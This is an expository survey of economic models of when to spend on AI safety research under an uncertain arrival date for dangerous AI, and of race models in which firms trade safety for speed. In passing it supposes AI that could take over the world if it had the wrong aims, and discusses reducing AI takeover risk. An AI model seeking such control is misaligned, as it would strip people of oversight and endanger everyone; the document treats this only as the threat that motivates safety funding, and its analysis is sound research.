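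Lichtenberg (1988), in *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment*, tested the prediction that effort rises as a project continues, using data on research projects that American defence contractors reported to the Defense Department. For each unfinished project, he divided the staff time planned for the next year by the average yearly staff time so far. After he dropped values above 4, the ratio averaged 1.30. Contractors planned about 14 percent more than they later spent, which accounts for about half of the excess over 1. The rest isn't far from the roughly 10 percent that the square-root model predicts for a project one year old at a 5 percent discount rate. But effort might also rise for other reasons, such as groundwork that must come before the main work. The theory also suggests that effort should rise less in basic research, whose difficulty is harder to judge in advance,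 but Lichtenberg found no such difference.

### What failure teaches about difficulty

In the same data, the hazard of completing a project rose at first and then fell. For development projects, the fall began after about a year and a half. One possible reason is that easy projects finish early and leave mostly hard ones behind. Similarly, a planner with a single project can take a long run of failure as a sign that the problem is hard. In Roberts and Weitzman's model, from *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (1981), the planner uses the latest information to decide on further funding.

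Suppose a laboratory costs 5 million dollars a year to run and a solution is worth 100 million. The possible hazards are the two from the earlier example of an unknown hazard, 20 percent a year if the problem is easy and 2 percent if it is hard. An easy problem is worth the cost, since it promises 20 million a year in expected gains, while a hard one promises only 2 million. The planner again starts with even odds, and each year of failure reduces the odds that the problem is easy by about 16 percent:

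| Years without success | Chance that the problem is easy | Estimated hazard | Expected yearly gain less cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.0% | 6.0 |
| 3 | 37% | 8.6% | 3.6 |
| 6 | 25% | 6.6% | 1.6 |
| 8.9 | 17% | 5.0% | 0 |
| 12 | 10% | 3.9% | −1.1 |

The planner should stop after 8.9 years without a solution. At that point, another year's work costs as much as its expected return, and further failure would make the prospects worse. The chance of getting that far without a solution is about 50 percent. In one case out of six, the planner will be abandoning an easy problem after bad luck.

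Research on either kind of problem is memoryless, but past failures still matter because they help the planner judge which kind this is.

Hussain, in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, considers the extreme case in which a hard problem is impossible. A firm's best effort at any moment is then the effort it would make if it knew the invention was possible, multiplied by the probability it currently assigns to that. Firms in this model never stop completely, because they can cut spending to any level. They would stop on a definite date only if research had a fixed running cost, like the laboratory's 5 million a year. Extra rivals raise effort in the short run but lower it later, because firms learn from one another's failures and lose hope sooner.

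Hussain's example is cold fusion. In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced energy by nuclear fusion at room temperature. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result, and most of them failed. Research then fell back to a low level, with a few scientists continuing it for years.

A firm can also learn from a rival's success. In Choi (1991), *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, firms don't know the true hazard rate of the research, and one may complete an intermediate stage first. This discourages the other firm by leaving it further behind, but also encourages it by showing that the problem may be easier than it had feared. If the encouragement is strong enough, the follower speeds up, whereas under ε-preemption it would drop out.

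In the laboratory example, a rival's success can be strong encouragement. Success is ten times as likely at any moment if the problem is easy, so news of a rival's success multiplies the odds that the problem is easy by ten. A firm about to give up, with odds of 1 to 5, would revise them to 2 to 1, and its estimated hazard would rise from 5 to 14 percent. This assumes that the rival faces an equally difficult problem and has no better methods. Choi suggests that the same model may help explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation.

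### When the awaited date is out of the planner's hands

Sometimes the planner is waiting for an event that spending cannot bring forward. In a 1974 model by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, a society uses up a limited resource, such as oil, while it waits for somebody to invent a substitute. If the invention would make the remaining oil worthless, the planner adds its full hazard rate to the discount rate, as Yaari's consumer does with the hazard rate of death.

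Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981), in *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, allowed the leftover stock to keep some of its value. Until the invention arrives, the value of a barrel must rise fast enough to reward the owner for holding it, including the risk that its price will drop. If q is the fraction of its value that a barrel would keep and λ is the hazard of the invention, the required rate of growth is

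r + λ(1 − q).

With a discount rate of 5 percent and an invention hazard of 10 percent, the value must grow at 15 percent a year if the invention would make the leftover oil worthless, 10 percent if it would halve the oil's value, and 5 percent if it would make no difference. If the leftover oil would be worthless and the benefit from using oil grows with the logarithm of the amount used, the planner should use the oil at a yearly rate of 15 percent of the remaining stock. After ten years without the invention, 22 percent would be left, compared with 61 percent if no substitute were ever expected.

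Replacing the random date with its average would give the wrong plan. A planner who knew the date could safely let the stock run out that day, but when the date is uncertain, some must always remain in case the invention is late. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that, compared with a planner who treats the average date as certain, one facing an uncertain date should initially use a large stock more slowly but a small stock faster, as long as demand responds enough to high prices in the small-stock case. Cutting present use also does more harm when the stock is small, which helps explain the second result. They admit that it surprised them, since scarcity seems to call for caution.

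A fund for safety research resembles a stock of oil that could lose its value if a substitute arrives. If dangerous AI arrives before the fund has spent its money, the remaining money may be useless. The hazard rate, meaning the chance of arrival at any given time, therefore counts against saving, just as the substitute's hazard rate counts against leaving oil in the ground. If half of the money's usefulness would survive, because it could still pay for work on later systems, only half of the hazard rate counts. The fund should also keep some money in case AI arrives later than expected. Unlike oil, which is useful as soon as somebody burns it, safety research may be of no use until dangerous AI arrives.

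The models of research projects assume that finishing earlier brings the reward earlier. Suppose instead that the planner with 20 units of work will receive the 100 million on a fixed date 20 years from now, provided the work is done by then. Finishing early then gains nothing, so the planner takes all 20 years, and annual spending rises from 0.34 million to 2.5 million instead of from 1.5 million to 5 million. Safety research is closer to this case if a safeguard finished early does no good until dangerous AI exists. But nobody knows when that will be, and a schedule that leaves most of the work for the last few years fails if dangerous AI arrives in year 10.

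## What changes when the uncertain date is a deadline for safety work?

In safety research, both the date the work succeeds and the date dangerous AI arrives are uncertain. Further preparation is too late once dangerous AI arrives, so the deadline hazard is the hazard rate of its arrival.

### Two clocks

Suppose safety is a single problem that researchers solve at a constant hazard s, and dangerous AI arrives at a constant hazard c. Safety then comes first with probability s/(s + c). If s is 5 percent a year and c is 10 percent, the chance is 33 percent. Doubling s to 10 percent raises it to 50 percent, and so does halving c, because only the ratio of the two hazards matters. A second doubling of s adds as much as the first, raising the chance to 67 percent, but a third adds less, raising it to 80 percent.

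The first of the two events comes after 1/0.15, or 6.7 years, on average, regardless of which one it is. So when researchers succeed in time, they take 6.7 years on average, although a hazard of 5 percent on its own implies 20. The average is shorter because it excludes the cases where AI arrives before researchers succeed, and these are more often the slow ones.

The same formula gives a firm's chance of beating its rivals to a patent in Loury's model. But Loury's rivals choose their effort in response to the firm's, while the deadline arrives at the same rate whatever safety researchers do. Loury's winner also receives a prize, and here there is no prize for whichever comes first, the safety work or the deadline.

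The example also treats safety as all or nothing, but a half-finished research programme might still improve the odds of a good outcome. Most models built for AI safety therefore assume that those odds rise with the stock of safety knowledge.

### How fast to spend a fund

A short derivation shows how a random deadline affects the timing of such work. It is only an illustration, and its assumptions are chosen to keep the algebra simple.

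Work done at date t helps only if AI arrives after t. Its value is the sum, over all later arrival dates, of the probability that AI arrives on that date times the amount a little more knowledge would raise the chance of success then. If the chance of success rises in proportion to knowledge, each unit of knowledge adds the same amount q. A unit produced at date t is then worth q times the chance that AI has not yet arrived, or qe^(−ct), where c is the deadline hazard. With a hazard of 10 percent a year, a unit finished in five years is worth 61 percent as much as one finished today.

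Now give a funder a sum of money M, which earns a return r until it is spent. Spending x a year produces √x units of knowledge a year, as in the earlier planning examples, so one more unit costs 2√x. In today's money it costs 2√x·e^(−rt), since a smaller sum set aside now would grow to cover it. On the best schedule, a dollar of today's money buys the same value at every date. The value of a unit falls at the rate c, so its cost in today's money must fall at c too. This means that √x grows at r − c, and spending grows at

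2(r − c).

If the deadline hazard exceeds the return on savings, spending should fall from the first day, whereas effort in ordinary projects usually rises towards completion.

The size of the fund determines where spending starts. In today's money, each year's spending is smaller than the last by the rate r − 2(r − c), which is 2c − r. If spending starts at x₀, the whole schedule therefore costs x₀/(2c − r), and this must equal M. So x₀ = (2c − r)M. The same argument applies at any later date, and the funder always spends the fraction

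2c − r

of its remaining capital each year. With a return of 5 percent:

| Deadline hazard | Share of capital spent each year | Yearly change in spending | Capital left after 10 years without AI | Chance that AI arrives within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | +2% | 122% | 33% |
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 100% | 39% |
| 10% | 15% | −10% | 37% | 63% |
| 20% | 35% | −30% | 5% | 86% |

At a deadline hazard of 10 percent, the funder will still have an average of 40 percent of the fund, in today's money, when AI arrives. The funder accepts this waste because AI may also come late.

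Moderate errors in the spending rate lose little of the benefit. A funder that should spend a fraction a of its capital but spends b instead gets 2√(ab)/(a + b) of the maximum benefit. If the right rate is 15 percent, spending either 5 or 45 percent loses 13 percent of the benefit, and spending 3 percent loses a quarter.

When c is at or below r/2, there is no best schedule. Suppose c is 2 percent and r is 5 percent. After a year's wait, the fund is 5 percent larger, but because of the square root it buys only about 2.5 percent more knowledge. Waiting also adds a 2 percent chance of being too late, so delaying the whole plan by a year brings a small net gain. The same is true of each further year's delay, but a funder who waits forever achieves nothing. When c is exactly r/2, delaying the whole plan makes no difference, but the funder can always gain by spreading the money over a longer period.

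The problem comes from assuming that the probability of success rises in proportion to knowledge without limit. A probability can't exceed 100 percent, so additional knowledge must eventually help less, and waiting to gain a huge amount of it stops being worthwhile.

If safety knowledge goes out of date at a rate δ and the deadline hazard is c, each unit of knowledge is worth only c/(c + δ) of what it would otherwise be worth. With δ at 3 percent and c at 10 percent, the loss is 23 percent. The schedule doesn't change, because the percentage loss is the same whenever the work is done.

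The formula's assumption that leftover money is worthless once AI arrives matters much more. If the money were just as useful afterwards, a funder who waited would risk losing the chance to do the work but not the money. The deadline hazard would then cancel out, and spending would rise at 2r, or 10 percent a year, until the fund began to run short. A firm that loses a patent race keeps whatever it hasn't spent, which explains why a threat had the opposite effect in Kamien and Schwartz's model, where the firm postponed spending when a rival might win first.

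### Which work should come first?

A planner can hold back people's working time as well as money. In his July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked the same question about working time, and his answer depends on the kind of work.

Ord's reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. Somebody who spends ten years on the safety of one kind of AI may find that another kind mattered more, that policy was more important than research, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

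Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Changing the direction of a whole effort does more good the sooner it happens. Training is useful for longer if it comes early in a career. Recruiting and fundraising can compound, and Ord suggested that an early hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. He thought that work on growth or direction could plausibly be ten times as valuable as ordinary work.

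Some research also has to be done in sequence, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so extra staff at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this last reason, because the business examples he knew of involved a head start of at most a couple of years.

He concluded that the next decade should go mainly to setting direction, building skills and growing the field, with most research on specific risks coming later. He allowed for some early research, mainly because it helps people judge whether a risk is real and makes the field credible enough to attract others.

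The dates he used make a large difference. In a survey of 174 experts, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. If the hazard is constant, a median of 26 years implies a hazard of 2.7 percent a year. At a return of 5 percent, the spending formula then puts spending at only 0.3 percent of capital a year, even before accounting for nearsightedness.

The formula can account for nearsightedness. If waiting makes research more productive at a rate of g per year, the planner subtracts g from c. A tenfold gain over 30 years gives a g of 7.7 percent, so even a deadline hazard of 10 percent counts as only 2.3 percent. That is below r/2, so the funder should hold back its money. Ord's advice therefore doesn't depend only on AI arriving late. But his factor of ten was a guess, and a gain that large is much less plausible when researchers can already study systems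 that resemble the dangerous ones.

### The case for preparing for early arrival

A year later, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason to do safety work early. If AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on its safety, so each extra year of work counts for more. Only people working now can prepare for that case, since people in later decades will be able to help only if AI arrives late.

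He compared two scenarios. In S, AI of roughly human level arrives within 20 years. In L, it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The value of a little extra work on scenario X is

v(X) = p(X) × m(X),

where p(X) is the probability of that scenario and m(X) is the chance that the extra work makes the difference.

To estimate m, he assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a few powers of ten. Suppose it is equally likely to take 100, 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years. Each tenfold increase in work then adds the same amount to the chance of success, so success rises with the logarithm of total work. One more researcher-year adds an amount proportional to 1 divided by the total. If R(X) is all the work the problem will ever receive before the deadline, and n(X) measures how relevant today's work will prove, then m(X) is proportional to n(X)/R(X). The comparison becomes

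v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × R(L)/R(S).

For the inputs he asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. Eight people estimated the first ratio after a discussion, and five people estimated each of the others without one:

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival to probability of late arrival | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
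| Total work, late to early | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done, late to early | 3 | 1 to 10 |

The first three medians multiply to about 3.3. Early arrival was thought much less likely, but the problem would receive only a tenth as much work, so an extra unit of direct work aimed at it was about three times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt then dropped the assumption that today's work has no effect on how much others do later. In his second model, work on each problem grows exponentially, and anyone who adds 1 percent to the existing total makes every later total 1 percent larger. With logarithmic returns, that extra 1 percent adds the same chance of success whenever AI arrives, so the arrival date drops out. What matters is how much work it takes to add 1 percent. This depends on the work already done, written h(X):

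v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

The medians give 0.22 times 3, or 0.66, so work on late arrival comes out about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. The problem still gets more total attention if AI comes late, but in this model early workers benefit from the extra attention instead of being crowded out by it.

He expected the truth to lie between the two models, which makes the two kinds of work roughly equal in value, and he only weakly favoured more work on early arrival. He also suspected that people avoid work on early arrival because it will probably look foolish later. Even if a 1 percent chance of early AI is the right estimate, in most of the 99 cases out of 100 where AI doesn't arrive early, the chance will seem in hindsight to have been close to zero.

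The threefold advantage is fragile. He points out that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's could reverse the result, and warns that much of the advantage comes from the logarithm. If success rose with the square root of total work instead, the tenfold difference in total work would count for a factor of only √10, or about 3.2. The ratio would then be 1.04, and the two kinds of work would be almost equally valuable.

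### Models that give a spending rate

Michael Dickens built a simple spending model for a group of donors with a fixed sum to invest or spend on safety research. The donors don't know when AI will arrive or how much research is needed, and they choose a new spending rate each decade. If AI typically arrives around 2050, the best rate peaks at about 3 percent of capital a year. If the median time to AI is only ten years, the best rate is 5 percent a year for the first decade and 1 to 2 percent afterwards if AI still hasn't arrived.

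These rates are low partly because the donors value any money left over after AI arrives safely. In an earlier version of the model, leftover money had no value, and the donors spent much faster.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built the most detailed of these models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human abilities across the board. A single funder holds all the money M for AI safety. It spends x a year on research and y a year on influence over the companies that develop AI. It has a stock of research R and a stock of influence I. With the default inputs, and with a prime for a yearly rate of change, the three stocks follow

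M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = k·y^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25I.

Doubling research spending produces only 23 percent more research, compared with 41 percent if research grew with the square root of spending. Research loses 3 percent of its relevance each year, while influence loses a quarter. Having influence makes it cheaper to gain more, but competition from other groups raises the price until influence costs fifty times as much as in 2015.

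The two stocks combine into a measure of preparedness,

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where γ is the weight on research and ρ measures how easily one stock can replace the other. If AGI arrives at that moment, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

This curve is S-shaped, so extra preparedness helps a great deal around S₀ and little far below or above it. The parameter l determines how steep the middle is. The funder maximizes the sum of Q(t)·p(t)·e^(−dt) over all arrival dates t, where p(t) is the probability of arrival at t and d is a 2 percent discount rate for other disasters that could make the work useless.

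The equations have no exact solution, so Cook and Corlouer solved them by computer, with no guarantee of finding the best schedule. For the years 2022 to 2030 they reported these average spending rates, as shares of the funder's capital:

| Difficulty of safety | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
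| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

They give more than one figure for two of the hard cases. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3 percent a year, and concluded that this was too little in nearly every case. The best schedule typically did 5 to 15 percent better than spending only the investment returns.

If safety is harder, the funder should spend faster when AGI is near but slower when AGI is far off. The S-shaped curve helps explain why. A funder far below the steep part gains little from small improvements, so if there is time, it should save until it can afford to reach the steep part.

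Most of the rates are also higher than the simple deadline formula would give. The formula gives about 5 percent a year instead of 12, assuming research returns like theirs, a long-run investment return of 8.5 percent, the 2 percent discount rate and a constant deadline hazard with a median of 18 years. The rising price of influence is probably one reason for the gap, since about half the money in their schedules goes to influence.

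They added a version in which the funder learns from a warning exactly when AGI will come. If the funder can spend 10 percent of its money in the last six months, the value of the best plan rises by 36 percent. If it can spend 20 percent in the last year, the value rises by 56 percent. In their results, the funder also spends faster before the warning, although one might expect it to save more. They suggested that the chance to spend late acts like a larger fund, which also leads to faster spending in their model.

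A reader noticed that the value of spending after the warning depended on whether the model counted money in dollars or millions of dollars, which can't be right. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after a warning. The estimated gain from a warning is therefore less trustworthy than the spending rates.

### Peak spending after the likeliest date

Cook and Corlouer tried a second model, in which the funder has resources that grow, such as skilled people, trust and money. The funder can use these up to get things that help immediately but soon lose their value, such as favours from AI developers. In every case, the best plan peaked after the single most likely date for AGI. One reader found this so odd that he wondered whether it refuted the model.

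The result seems less strange given that Cook and Corlouer used a lognormal distribution for arrival dates, which rises quickly to a peak and then has a long tail. With a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2040 and a 75 percent chance by 2060, the peak comes in about 2027, when the chance that AGI has already arrived is only 13 percent. A funder that waited until 2028 would still act before AGI arrived in most cases.

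Their explanation is that waiting is better as long as the stock grows faster than the probability of arrival declines. They assume very fast growth, starting at 40 percent a year and settling at 20. With ordinary investment returns the peak would come sooner, so the growth rate is more open to doubt than the logic.

Another critic questioned the assumption of a single funder. If one donor controls only part of the money, others may spend less when it spends more, and the problem becomes a game like those between rival firms. Cook replied that donors to AI safety have similar enough goals for the simplification to work. He and Corlouer thought that leaving out research by people the funder doesn't pay was a more serious omission. The funder's schedule hardly matters if outsiders do a lot of the research.

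Cook guessed most of the roughly 40 inputs himself, spending "at least five minutes" on each and sometimes no more. He later drew nearly all of them at random from wide ranges to find a rate that did well across many cases. The best constant rate was then only 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8 percent before that year and 6 percent after.

### What these authors took from economics

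These models are much less directly connected to the older economics than their form suggests. Ord mentions *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book about why adding programmers doesn't always speed up a software project. Cotton-Barratt builds on Ord's essay and other work from his own institute, and cites no economics papers.

Cook and Corlouer cite economic models, but not models of patent races or the early work on planning research. They cite Philip Trammell's models of patient philanthropists, who invest now to give more later, a version by Alaya in which existential risk changes over time, and a model by Sempere and Trammell of how to divide effort between direct work and building a movement. They also cite the 2020 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone.

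Their method is optimal control, which Dorfman explained in economic terms, and their stocks of research and influence have shadow prices just as capital does. This link to economics is substantive, whereas a deadline hazard resembles the threat from a rival in Kamien and Schwartz's work only in form.

### What has changed since

The inputs from 2015 and 2022 are now out of date. The median estimate of 0.22 in Cotton-Barratt's report implies an 18 percent chance of AI arriving by 2035, given that it arrives by 2085. More than half of the wealth that Cook and Corlouer counted as available to the wider movement belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after they published.

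Forecasts have also moved. Ord's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* reports that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period. His own median date for transformative AI was 2038. He uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims, and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. He put a 10 percent chance on its arriving within 3 years and another 10 percent on its taking more than 100. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he still thought it was likely a decade away.

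He mainly argues that planners should take the whole range seriously instead of choosing a short or a long forecast. A constant hazard can't represent such a range. His figures imply an average hazard of about 4.5 percent a year over the next five years, but under 2 percent over the rest of the century or so if 2038 passes without transformative AI. At a 5 percent return, the simple spending formula would then imply saving, and Dickens's donors likewise slow their spending after the median date.

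Uncertainty about the hazard also lowers initial spending. Suppose the deadline hazard is equally likely to be 4 percent or 20 percent a year. At the average of 12 percent, the formula gives spending of 19 percent of capital a year. But a funder who allows for both possibilities should start at 8.6 percent and slow to 4.1 percent after ten years without AI. Money kept for the low-hazard case has many more years to grow and be useful, and each year without AI makes that case more likely. This may partly explain why Cook's randomized inputs gave lower rates than most of his fixed ones.

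Ord applies similar reasoning to careers. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, so writing it keeps 80 percent of the value it would have with no deadline. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI. He accepts Cotton-Barratt's point that work is scarcer now than it will be later, and says this can matter more than the risk of being too late. But he thinks governments and universities prepare too little for AI to arrive early, while people who already work on AI risk may be betting on it too heavily.

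### Do short timelines offer more leverage?

Some of his readers disagreed. One argued in the EA Forum discussion of *Broad Timelines* that most people should still concentrate on early arrival. This reader put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. The reader also argued that it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little, that early arrival is more dangerous and so leaves more risk to remove, and that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late. Work aimed at late arrival seems less useful if AI comes early.

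*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought published as a rough note, adds a factor that Cotton-Barratt left out. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. Forethought compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. A slower transition gives institutions time to prevent a small group from seizing power, but a long delay makes it more likely that authoritarian governments will lead. Forethought guesses that the future is worth 30 to 50 percent more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55 to 90 percent more than if it comes in 2045.

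Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start at once may well manage this, because few others will have time to help. Funders probably can't, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. With more time, they can build organisations and perhaps pay for large amounts of AI labour. For reducing takeover risk, Forethought therefore favours the nearer end of a 2-to-10-year range for direct work and the further end for money. It estimates that efforts to improve the future in other ways do the most good if AI research takes more than ten years to automate.

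These comparisons leave out the probability of each date, so a planner must still multiply by it. An adjustment of 30 to 50 percent is also small compared with the tenfold difference in total work that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues expected. The answer therefore depends more on how crowded the field will be and on whether early work attracts later work or duplicates it, neither of which anyone has measured.

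Another commenter on *Broad Timelines* thought that people were hedging against early arrival in the wrong way, with too much research on making AI safe and too little effort to delay it. None of these spending models includes that choice, because each takes the arrival dates as given. Cook and Corlouer left out delay on the grounds that funders could do little to postpone an early arrival. In the two-clock model, halving the deadline hazard helps as much as doubling the pace of safety research, which suggests that delay would be very valuable if funders could achieve it.

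## What happens when racing endangers every competitor?

A race to build dangerous AI differs from a patent race because a winner that rushes may destroy every competitor, including itself. Each competitor therefore weighs its chance of winning against this shared danger.

Suppose three laboratories are each worth 100 million dollars. One of them can gain 2 million by working faster, but this adds one percentage point to the risk of a disaster that would destroy all three. The extra risk costs each laboratory an expected 1 million. The first laboratory still gains 1 million overall, so it speeds up, although the three together lose 1 million. If the 2 million came from its rivals, as part of a patent prize does, the three together would lose 3 million.

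The shared danger also gives each laboratory some reason to be careful. If the gain were less than 1 million, the laboratory would hold back even without an agreement. Economists disagree about how much restraint this produces, mainly because their models differ in what competitors can choose.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; a version appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

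A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ determines how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, the gaps in ability between teams are usually too wide to close by dropping precautions.

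Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All n teams then choose the same safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it s instead of s(1 − e), a gain of se. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is now higher by ε. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

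s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this exceeds 1.

With more rivals, a team gains as much as before from cutting its safety but risks less, because it is less likely to win anyway. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent.

If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team. To win, the second team must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. That would give it a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, and still win. Extra teams raise the danger by narrowing the typical lead. If μ is 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five.

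In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take greater risks. For μ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

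The danger is lowest in every row when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows a rival is close behind knows that taking precautions could make it lose the race, whereas a team that knows no capabilities has to choose one level of safety for all cases. Whether the danger is higher when teams know all capabilities or only their own depends on the other parameters. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, it is 42 percent if they know all capabilities and 33 percent if they know only their own.

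Extra teams can also make the race safer if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the probability of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks in this case and a weak team seldom beats four others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust to reduce enmity between teams, and encouraging mergers to reduce the number of teams. They expect that little can be done to control what teams know. Their warning about information also depends on each team choosing its level of safety only once, so no team in the model can see a rival neglect safety and respond.

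### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed improve a firm's chance of being first, while resources put into safety lower the risk of disaster but delay the AI. When a fixed total of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so the AI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

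Once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a disaster would harm a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so the firm might as well try to win.

Two firms can each have reason to race to build an AI even when both would be better off if neither built it. Suppose that a successful AI is worth 60 to its builder and nothing to its rival, that a disaster costs each of them 100, and that the two outcomes are equally likely whoever builds it. A firm that builds the AI expects −20, compared with 0 if neither firm builds it. But if its rival is already racing, a firm expects −50 if it stays out and −35 if it joins with an even chance of winning, so it joins.

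Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few competitors, extra resources can make the AI safer, because firms put some of them into safety. A limit on computing power could therefore do harm in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to go slower, since its rivals should respond by slowing down too.

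### Pacing without an outside authority

Unlike the two models above, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows each of two firms to watch its rival and change speed at any time. Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 ("pausing") and 1 ("racing"). The capability frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm.

A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits occurs with hazard λ. This is a state risk, so if the firms pause above the threshold, the danger continues until safety catches up. The hazard may rise with the distance above the threshold, but a constant hazard is easier to work out by hand.

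A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits proportional to e^(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate β. In this example, the unit of time is a year, g = 0.5, α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and the discount rate is 0.3. Both firms start at the threshold.

If both race, their profits grow at α − β, or 0.2 a year, but they face the hazard λ. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at only 0.1 a year, without danger. As multiples of current yearly profit, each firm is worth

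1/(0.3 − 0.2 + λ) = 1/(0.1 + λ) if both race, and

1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 if both pace.

Pacing is better for both firms once the annual hazard of disaster, λ, exceeds 0.1. At a hazard of 0.05, racing is worth 6.7, and a firm that races can expect at least that much whatever its rival does. Neither firm would therefore keep an agreement to pace for ever, even though ten years of racing would bring a 39 percent chance of disaster.

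Even above 0.1, the firms may race. If they start level and one races, the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the racing firm sets the frontier. The slower firm would only lose profits. Between 0.1 and 0.2, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy also covers firms that are not level with each other or with the threshold. A follower always races to catch up, while the leader may race a little further before stopping to wait. If the firms are level and slightly above the threshold, both pause until safety catches up. If they are too far above it, they race instead of waiting. With a hazard of 0.15, this happens when the frontier is about half a unit ahead, a gap that safety would take about a year to close. Firms that would have paced from the start may therefore refuse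 to start pacing later.

Above 0.2, racing in every situation stops being an equilibrium. A leader at the safety threshold would now rather stay there than race, even though its rival is catching up. The two cutoffs are

(1 − g)(α − β) = 0.1 and (1 − g)α = 0.2.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth when both firms race instead of pacing, and the upper cutoff is the extra growth when one firm speeds up and its rival doesn't change its path. Faster safety progress lowers both. If g rose to 0.75, the cutoffs would fall to 0.05 and 0.1. So in this model, safety research also helps by making firms more willing to wait.

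### Why hidden progress matters

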